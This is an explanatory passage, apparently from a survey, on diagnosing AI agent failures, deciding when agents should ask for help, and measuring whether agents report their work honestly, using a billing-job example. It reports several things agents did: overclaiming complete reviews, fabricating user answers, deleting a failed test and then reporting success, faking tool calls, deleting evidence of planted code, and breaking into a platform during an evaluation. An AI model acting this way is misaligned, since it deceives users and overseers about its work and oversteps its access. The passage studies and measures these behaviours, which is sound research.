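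The labels have to match what the agent was asked. Step confidence concerns whether each step is right, but a benchmark like Who&When labels only the decisive error. If the company treated all other steps as right, it would mislabel the six or seven other errors in a typical run from Qi and colleagues' sample and penalise an agent for rightly doubting them. Wrong diagnoses can also make an agent's accurate doubts look mistaken. If a judge identifies the decisive step in only half of the runs, an agent whose lowest confidence always falls on that step will agree with the judge in only about half of them. The judge also shouldn't see the agent's confidence, or it may blame the steps the agent doubted.

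Past diagnoses can help an agent more directly. Qi and colleagues took the advice TrajDebug produced from failures on a third of the tasks and added it to an agent's instructions for the rest. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78.2% to 83.9%, while advice from a plain reading of the failures raised it only to 78.5%.

A model that diagnoses failures well may not be as good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs in progress. A supervisor saw each irreversible action in advance and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when diagnosing after the fact but only 30.6 when supervising. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models tested in both roles showed no significant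 difference between them.

### Ambiguous causes, multiple causes and missing successes

People often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators working separately had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure instead of settling on one answer.

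Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the first change to the database that put the goal out of reach. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the decisive-error label goes to the point where it stopped. A rule that always picks the last step is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined, without reading the run. On the failures that replay could confirm, the rule's accuracy falls to near chance.

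Researchers can avoid ambiguous labels by inserting an error at a known step, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time. The classifier was right on 65.7% of inserted errors and GPT-4.1 on 48.1%, but on natural errors the classifier's accuracy was 20.0% and GPT-4.1's was 54.5%. The two tied on the full test only because of its mix of failures.

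A run may also contain several errors that would each have been enough to ruin it. If the billing agent uses the wrong rate and also emails the wrong customers, correcting either error alone doesn't rescue the run, so changing one step at a time in a replay reveals no cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the blame using Shapley values. A step's Shapley value is how much changing that step affects the outcome, averaged over every order in which the steps could be changed. The two errors here would each get half the blame. But the ignored warning and the wrong rate in the earlier example would also get half each, even though correcting either one would have been enough, so the shares alone don't show how many errors need fixing. Shah tested the method only on synthetic models with known causes.

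A sample of only failed runs can make a common habit look like a cause of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to an earlier study in which failures to verify work were frequent even in successful runs. Such a sample also distorts any check of the agent's confidence. In 100 runs of the billing job as first described, the tax rate is right in 60, but in only about 5 of the 45 runs that fail. An agent that correctly states 0.60 confidence in the tax rate every time would look badly overconfident to a company that examined only the failed runs. To measure calibration, the company also has to label steps in successful runs.

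## Acting on a located gap: look up, check, ask, undo or stop

An agent that finds a gap while it is still working can act on it in the current run, whereas a diagnosis after a failure can only improve later runs. The right response depends on the kind of gap.

| Kind of gap | Response | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | Look it up, or ask someone likely to know | Find the old tax rate in the official schedule |
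| Ambiguous request | Ask the person who made it | Overwrite the invoices or issue credit notes? |
| Unreliable tool | Check the result against another source | Compare the invoice search with monthly sales |
| Inherited error | Undo the wrong result and redo what depends on it | Correct the rate and recompute the totals |
| Missing ability | Stop that part and hand it over | Leave closed invoices to a clerk |
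| Missing permission | Ask for approval and wait | Have finance approve the live write |

An agent wastes effort when its response doesn't fit the kind of gap it has found. Lin and colleagues point out that searching can't settle what a user meant by an unclear request, and that asking users for facts they may not know takes up their time without closing the gap.

### What an answer is worth

An agent can choose a response by the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do with an answer than without one. Suppose a correct billing run is worth 100 to the company, an undetected failure is worth -100, declining the run is worth 0, and each question subtracts 5 for staff time and delay.

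| Choice | Chance of success | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | – | – | 0 |
| Guess the rate | 0.553 | 55.3 − 44.7 | 11 |
| Ask about the rate | 0.904 | 90.4 − 9.6 − 5 | 76 |
| Ask at all six steps | At most 1 | 100 − 30 | At most 70 |

The answer about the rate is worth about 70 before subtracting the cost of asking, so the agent should ask even if the question cost ten times as much. Asking at every step is worse than asking once, even if the answers remove every error, because the five extra questions cost 25 and removing the remaining risk adds only 19.

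The value of a question also depends on the other gaps. While the rate is still a guess, a perfect answer about step 5 would add 3.4, which is too little to justify asking. Once the agent has the rate, the same answer would add 5.6, which is just enough. The agent should therefore settle the largest gap first and then recalculate.

An agent that considers only its chance of success misses most of this. Under Chow's rule, a 1970 result for systems that can either answer or abstain, a system answers whenever its confidence is above a threshold. With the values above, that threshold is 0.5, so the billing agent would go ahead at 0.55 and accept 11 instead of 76. Lin and colleagues describe an alternative that compares actions by how much each would improve the expected result. Two runs can have the same risk of failure even though a simple question may save one and the other has already done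 its damage.

Fixed thresholds on step confidence, such as the 0.8 used by AUQ, also don't adjust for the stakes. Here, asking is worthwhile whenever confidence in the rate is below about 0.95. If success were worth only 5 and failure only −5, asking wouldn't be worthwhile even at a confidence of 0.60.

The person answering has to know more than the agent. If the finance department had only a 62% chance of remembering the old rate correctly, its answer would add less than 4, while asking would still subtract 5. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues say that an agent should hand over the decisions that an expert would improve by more than asking subtracts, rather than simply the ones it is least sure of.

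Looking something up usually takes less effort than asking. Suppose a search takes 1 unit of effort and finds the rate 70% of the time, while asking takes 5 units. Searching first and asking only when the search fails then takes 2.5 units on average. This is less effort than asking straight away as long as the search works more than 20% of the time. But the agent must recognise when a search has failed, and a search that returns today's rate instead of the one the agent needs looks like a success.

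The wording of a question affects how much the agent learns. One method that Lin and colleagues describe picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants the most, and the same idea applies to facts. When ten samples split six, two and two among three tax rates, the uncertainty is 1.37 bits. "Was it 8%?" would remove 0.97 bits on average, and "What was the rate?" would remove all of it. But uncertainty that doesn't affect the result isn't worth a question. An agent evenly split between two subject lines for the email has a full bit of uncertainty, but it has no need to ask if either would do.

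### Safe work first, irreversible steps last

While the agent waits for the rate, it can do the safe steps with a placeholder and hold back steps 5 and 6, the live write and the emails. A late answer then adds little work, because the agent only has to fill in the rate and rerun the calculation.

Lin and colleagues note that handing over a decision is most valuable before an irreversible action, since that action can rule out good outcomes. But waiting can also be useful, because later results may show that the agent doesn't need help. The agent can therefore wait to ask, as long as it leaves enough time for a reply before the first step it can't undo.

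Preparing an undo moves that moment later. If the agent saves the old totals before step 5, it can restore them afterwards. It can't recall the emails sent in step 6, so it should check the live records before starting that step.

Undoing a step limits the harm but doesn't supply the missing fact. If the agent guesses the rate, a check catches half of the failed runs before the emails go out, and restoring the records returns the value of those runs to 0, the expected value rises from 11 to 33. Even if the check caught every failure, the expected value would be only 55, compared with 76 for asking.

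If nobody answers, the agent has to choose between guessing and delivering part of the work. An agent that treats unfinished work as worthless should guess, because a guess is worth 11 and a partial result is worth 0. A benchmark that gives credit only for finished tasks creates the same incentive. But a list of affected invoices and a tested calculation would save the finance department much of the work. If they are worth more than 11, delivering them is better than guessing. If they are worth 30 and the finance department answers 70% of the time, then asking first and delivering them if nobody answers is worth about 61.

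The agent should clearly flag the partial result, or someone may mistake the placeholder for the real rate. It should name the missing rate, list the steps that depend on it and report where it has looked. It should also say that it has not changed the live records or emailed anyone.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent gets it. They used 84 task variants from the LHAW benchmark, each with information missing, covering tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro). The agents couldn't ask questions. A simulated user sent the missing information at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed. The researchers compared these runs with ones where the agent had the information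 from the start or never got it. In all, the study included more than 6,000 runs with four models.

The table shows the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| What was missing | Given at start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
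| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal at 10% of the run raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, but supplying it at 70% brought no improvement. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning CSV. Agents that learned this early produced CSV from the start, while those that learned it at 90% had already finished the work in the wrong format.

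Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing input, such as which file holds the data, helps until about halfway through a task, because agents can discover some inputs by exploring. The MCP-Atlas results support this only weakly, since supplying an input 30% or 50% of the way through raised success by three points. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying an input still helped at 90%, but so did supplying a goal.

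The samples are small, with only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model behind each row of the table. Some figures are higher than those for agents that had the information from the start, probably by chance. The benefit was statistically significant only for goals and constraints whose absence normally caused failure, and only up to 30% of the way through the run. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely even with full information that it made no clear difference when they received a missing goal.

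The researchers explain the loss of value by commitment, which is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing item:

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment).

After step 4 of the billing job, two of the four steps depend on the tax rate, so the answer would be worth at most half of its original value. This estimate is too low if the agent can rerun the calculation in seconds, because the formula treats every action as irreversible, whether it is a calculation or an email to customers.

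In another 300 sessions on seven office tasks, the agents could ask questions themselves. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing, but GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which would be late to ask about a missing goal on MCP-Atlas. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. With only seven tasks and many other differences between the models, this doesn't show that asking less is better.

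### Needless questions and missed ones

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalises agents both for asking needless questions and for failing to ask when they need to. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks contains three to five blockers, which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. A simulated person answers a question only if it concerns a blocker and otherwise calls it irrelevant.

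Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The benchmark combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions were relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

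The table shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
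| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

Part of the drop occurs because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. If it has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 13% of attempts.

Agents found most blockers by working on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask from the task description alone. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss many gaps, but waiting is also risky because Gulati and colleagues found that some answers lose their value quickly. An agent can address both problems by starting with actions that only read, such as inspecting the invoices and tax tables, and asking before it changes anything.

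Some agents noticed a gap but didn't act on it. In 45% of the cases Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing.

Ask-F1 doesn't account for the stakes. In the billing job, an agent that asks at all six steps has perfect recall but 17% precision, so it scores 29%, while an agent that asks only about the tax rate scores 100%. Yet asking all six questions can be worth up to 70, close to the 76 for asking only about the tax rate and far more than the 11 for guessing. The number of questions is even less informative. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about vague instructions equally often can differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is necessary.

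### Stated and silent assumptions

An agent that doesn't ask can still report what it assumed. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' responses to missing information into five categories.

| Response | What a billing agent would do |
|---|---|
| Ask and wait | Ask for the rate and calculate no totals until the answer comes |
| Proceed and ask | Draft the totals at 8% and ask whether 8% is right |
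| State an assumption | Draft the totals at 8% and report that it assumed this rate |
| Assume silently | Use 8% as if it were an established fact |
| Omit | Leave out the affected totals without explanation |

The researchers ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, and a language model labelled the agents' behaviour. Across 14 of the models, agents stated an assumption without asking in an average of 35.5% of the cases where information was missing. When asked what they typically do, the same models chose this behaviour 62.1% of the time. A company should therefore check an agent's records before relying on what it says about its habits.

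GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often assumed silently. Unexplained omission was rare in the two Gemma 4 models for which the paper gives a figure, at 1.6% of all labels. These shares are approximate, because even human annotators agreed on the label only 63% of the time across all the behaviours studied.

An agent that makes a silent assumption may have noticed the gap and not mentioned it, or may never have noticed it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which classifies research agents in a similar way, labels an answer with no sign of the gap as "no recognition". A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the answer alone, but sometimes can from the agent's earlier reasoning.

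Stating an assumption is enough if someone reads it before acting on the result. Song and colleagues give the example of a user without a car who books accommodation from a travel plan and only then discovers that the plan assumed driving. In the billing job, the agent can ask and keep working during the first four steps, but it should ask and wait for an answer before the live write and the emails.

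### A calibrated threshold for asking

Calculating the value of information requires reliable probabilities, which agents often lack. Conformal prediction instead uses past cases to set a threshold for asking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots in a method called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option's score is the probability the model gives it.

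To set the threshold, the researchers collect N cases with a known right option and record the model's score for that option. For an error rate of ε, they choose the highest threshold that at least (N + 1)(1 − ε) of these scores reach. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

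Suppose the billing agent scores a tax rate of 8% at 0.6, and rates of 7% and 9% at 0.2 each. If the threshold is 0.15, all three rates remain, so the agent asks. If the threshold is 0.25, only 8% remains, so the agent uses it.

The method guarantees that the right option is among those kept in at least 1 − ε of new cases on average, if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. If people also choose correctly and the robot can carry out their choice, tasks succeed at least that often. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but poor scores lead to more questions. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, tries to align the scores better with success by also considering whether an action is feasible.

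A guarantee that holds on average doesn't protect every case, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) notes for a similar method. With a threshold of 0.25, the billing agent would use 8% without asking, and if its score of 0.6 is accurate, it would be wrong in 40% of such cases. Easier decisions could still keep the overall error rate below 10%.

The ordinary method doesn't apply to runs of several steps, because the robot's actions affect what it sees next. Each step can have its own guarantee, but Lin and colleagues note that the permitted error rates must then be added together unless there is a model of how the steps depend on each other. With a permitted error rate of 1% per step, up to 50% of 50-step runs could fail, and there is no guarantee for 100-step runs.

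Ren and colleagues avoid this by treating each run as a single case. They record the lowest score that any correct action received during the run and use these minimums to set one threshold for every step, so the guarantee covers the whole run. They tested this on a robot that sorted toy food in several steps, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

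An agent would need even more help on longer runs, because the threshold has to be low enough to include the lowest-scoring right action in most runs. Suppose a right action scores below 0.1 at 1% of steps, independently. About 40% of 50-step runs then contain at least one such action, so a target of 75% requires a threshold below 0.1, which also includes more wrong options.

The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, which have a fixed number of steps and contain only correct actions up to each decision. A billing agent's runs may differ because the agent may search one archive or five, encounter an unfamiliar database or continue from its own mistake. Deciding when to stop by looking at the results can also remove the guarantee. *From Debate to Decision* describes agents that debate in rounds and act as soon as one option remains, but the guarantee holds only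 for a round chosen in advance.

Some methods don't provide such a guarantee. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a system that decides at each step whether a small model needs help. Its confidence is meant to be accurate on average, which doesn't limit the chance of a wrong decision at any particular step. A billing company could still use a calibrated threshold to decide when the agent should ask about a draft. The company should require approval for the live write and the emails even when only one option remains.

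## Measuring whether an agent is honest about each step

When an agent finishes a job, stops partway or asks a question, someone has to use its report to decide what to do next, usually without reading the whole trajectory. The report can mislead that person in several ways, and a checker needs different evidence to detect each one.

| Kind of error | In the billing job | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
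| Honest mistake | The agent reads the rate from an outdated table and reports exactly that | The trajectory and the correct rate |
| Poor calibration | It states 0.95 for steps that are right 75% of the time | Many steps, each labelled right or wrong |
| False account | It reports checking the official schedule but never opened it | The trajectory |
| Statement against its own belief | Its reasoning notes that it couldn't find the rate, but its report calls the rate confirmed | The trajectory and a sign of what it believed |

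If an agent is 95% confident in a step and gets it wrong, that doesn't show poor calibration, because a well-calibrated agent will get about one in twenty such steps wrong. A single step can show that an agent gave a false account, but a grader who looks only at the outcome will miss it. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an agent changed a customer's flights and got full marks, although it had told the customer a made-up departure time.

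It is hardest to establish that an agent said something it did not believe. What the agent wrote earlier in the run is one sign of its belief. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied projects in which a planted file replaces a legitimate code module and runs when the module is loaded. Agents triggered the planted code in 62 trials. They expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of those, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue. Three of the 13 denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

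These results are strong evidence that agents give false accounts but weaker evidence that they lie. An agent that noticed a risk may not have realised that the code had already run, or it may have considered the risk irrelevant to the request. To show that an agent contradicted its belief, a checker needs evidence of what the agent believed about the same fact. Honesty benchmarks ask a model what it believes and then press it to say something else, but an agent at work rarely states its beliefs so clearly.

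A checker can more easily separate a mistake from a fabrication. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) had a language model judge real coding sessions. The judge's instructions treat a false claim as a mistake only if the agent had something to misread, such as a log line or a partial result. If the session contains no source for the claim, it counts as a fabrication. In one session, a broken tool for questioning the user returned sixteen empty answers. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice that the user had supposedly made, and it saved these choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

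### What developers ask of their agents

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both call for honesty. The constitution asks Claude to be open in its work about what it has and hasn't done, how sure it is of its conclusions, and what it got wrong. The second of these requests corresponds to good calibration.

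The companies also test for violations. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. An agent's report can therefore be false even if the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

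### Comparing the report with the transcript

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues introduced in September 2026, measures only whether an agent did the work it reported, so it doesn't need to establish what the agent believed. In each of its five tasks, an agent must review a collection of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and report how it scoped the review. Every collection fits in the context windows of all eight commercial models tested, so those models had room to read every file.

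The test has three steps:

1. Before the run, a program finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file.
2. After the run, the program searches everything the agent's tools returned. A file counts as opened if at least one of its unique lines appears there. Its name or path isn't enough.
3. If any file is unopened, a language model compares the agent's report with the list of opened and unopened files. It classes the report as an admission if it discloses the gap, an explicit overclaim if it claims a complete review, and an omission if it does neither.

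Explicit overclaims and omissions both count as misleading. The test compares the tools' output with the agent's report and doesn't require judging intent, so an agent that lost count gets the same result as one that lied.

This test produced the rates given in the first section. Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, 67.9% of the reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. The table shows how five of the models reported their incomplete reviews.

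| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |

A test that counted only explicit false claims would make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest of these models, although Grok-4.6 hid the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. A report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had opened only 136 of them.

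The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection to see whether false claims of coverage hid real problems. Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

The 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews only, so this rate can rise even when agents mislead fewer users. In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required agents to delegate work to subagents or forbade it. Delegation reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 per 600 runs but raised the share of them that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

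The judging model classified reports consistently, giving the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews. But the test counts a file as opened even if the agent read only part of it. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. In one review that the test counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol saw only 57% of the lines in the proofs but reported that it had read all 240.

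An agent can also open a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some runs it restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. A transcript test would pass these reports because the model had received the text. The five tasks are also designed to be demanding, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

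### False claims in real work reports

Yang and colleagues studied a wider range of false claims in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. To find out what kinds occur, they classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. A few of these claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
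|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported that it was done after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported that a fix was part of a code change that had been merged before the fix existed |

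Overstated success takes three forms. In 110 claims, the agent reported complete work although a required part was missing. In 71, the result didn't work under a condition the claim covered. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that everything worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real software and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. A billing agent would make the same error if its test passed on the copy and it then reported, on that basis, that the live invoices were correct.

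These shares cover errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so subtler kinds may be more common than the shares suggest. The first section's finding that 37.24% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim comes from a separate sample of 435 reports, with at most one per session. Most of the affected reports had more than one such claim, and 13.1% of all reports had three or more, so counting only the number of affected reports hides much of the difference between them.

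The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the trajectory that led to it, splits the report into claims, and checks each claim for the four categories of error. It must quote evidence for every verdict. The researchers compared FaithDetector with the same model asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| On 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Simple request |
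|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occur because it requires too much proof. In one report, the agent stated that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does so, but FaithDetector flagged the statement because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The researchers also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, which would make it look better than it is.

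### What a summary leaves out

A report can be true and still leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages in SWE-chat with the logs of their tool calls. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. They also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its average F1 score was 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

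Most of this gap arises because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so the claims could cover at most 7% of the actions, even if one of them, such as "I read all 30 tax tables", described many actions. The gap also differed by only 1.6 percentage points between sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code and sessions where they didn't. Low coverage is therefore normal for a summary and is poor evidence of dishonesty.

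More troublingly, the further an agent's actions were from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions, with a correlation of 0.55. For example, a billing agent that planned to look up a rate in the official schedule but used one from memory might still report the lookup. The measure compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that the reports were false or that the agents meant to mislead.

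Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, and the model found no support for 35.3% of them. That figure is probably too low, because when they checked 99 claims by hand, they found support for only 36%, while the model had found support for 67%. They drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure.

### Why the rates differ

Zhang measured overselling in 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better verified than the trajectory supports. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as finished. The table compares the study's results with those of the other studies.

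| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that the report doesn't mention | 90.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, among all reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions with overselling | 34.7% |
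| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Transluce sessions with overselling | 5.7% |
| Zhang | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

Three of these studies used SWE-chat, so much of the spread comes from what they counted. The drop from 34.7% to 1.8% comes only from limiting the count to severe overselling. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant, for example because the agent's reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false, or if it had serious consequences, such as hiding an untested change to live software.

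The rates of 37.2% and 34.7% are close, but they measure different things. Yang and colleagues examined one report per session, whereas Transluce's judge examined every message to the user and counted a false claim even if the agent later corrected it. If both had used the same standard, Transluce's rate should be higher. It is slightly lower, probably because the judge's standard was stricter, counting a false claim only if an accurate statement would have been easy to make and a reasonable user would have been misled. The judge may also have missed some cases, since *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that omissions were hard to detect.

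How often agents misreport their work also depends on the people and the tasks. The same judge found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, but the study doesn't establish why. OverclaimBench has the highest rates of misleading reports partly because its long, tedious reviews give agents many chances to leave work undone.

Finally, the rate depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second model check the integrity of 30 research papers written by AI agents. It passed twice as many as the benchmark's official judge did, although both ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order. A company comparing agents therefore has to use the same tasks, judge and unit of counting for all of them.

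### A ledger of steps

None of these rates measures whether an agent's doubts fall on the right steps. A ledger can measure both this and whether the agent's account is true. The ledger below is an illustration, not an established benchmark. For each step, it lists what the agent claimed, what the record shows, whether a later check found the step correct, how confident the agent was, and whether it raised a flag. In this version of the billing job, the agent prepares the correction in ten steps and stops before the live write.

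| Step | Claim | Record | Later check | Confidence | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found 412 affected invoices | Query returned 412 | Right | 0.95 | – |
| 2 | Used 8%, from memory | No lookup | Wrong | 0.60 | Unchecked |
| 3 | Rounded each line, by assumption | No policy opened | Right | 0.60 | Assumed |
| 4 | Recomputed 412 totals | Script produced 412 totals | Right | 0.95 | – |
| 5 | Tested the totals twice on a copy | One test | Right | 0.95 | – |
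| 6 | Totals match ten invoices that finance corrected by hand | Output lists ten differences | Wrong | 0.95 | – |
| 7 | Set aside 31 closed invoices | Query marked 31 as closed | Right | 0.95 | – |
| 8 | Matched invoices to customers by email address | Script used email addresses | Wrong | 0.95 | – |
| 9 | Drafted 350 emails | 350 drafts saved | Right | 0.95 | – |
| 10 | Saved the old totals | Backup file exists | Right | 0.95 | – |

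Eight of the ten claims match the record. Step 8 is an honest mistake: the agent accurately reported what it did, but the step was wrong because some customers share an email address. At step 5, the work was sound but the agent's account of it was false. At step 6, both the work and the account were wrong, and the ledger can't show whether the agent misread the output or knew about the differences.

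Software outside the agent's control has to record what the agent does. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Checking the files at the end of a run isn't enough, because in the experiments with planted code, agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the evidence that the code had run, and only a separate history of the file system revealed this.

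The record must also show where each result came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in agents' research papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these errors. In the billing job, the same check would accept a wrong tax rate of 8% if the tax table listed that rate for another region. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) argues that the record should distinguish a project's own tests from scripts the agent wrote.

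The later check needs evidence that the agent couldn't tailor its work to. In *AgentSWE*, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), coding agents built other agents and could test them on a few example cases. Agents that were built from scratch and scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged only 9.9 on cases their builders hadn't seen. A builder could therefore report its example score truthfully even though its work had mostly failed.

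### Scoring the ledger

The agent flagged two steps, and one of them was wrong, so its flag precision is 1/2. It flagged one of the three wrong steps, so its flag recall is 1/3. To get the Brier score, the checker averages the squared errors:

| Steps | Squared error of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong step at 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.360 |
| One right step at 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Two wrong steps at 0.95 | 0.9025 | 1.805 |
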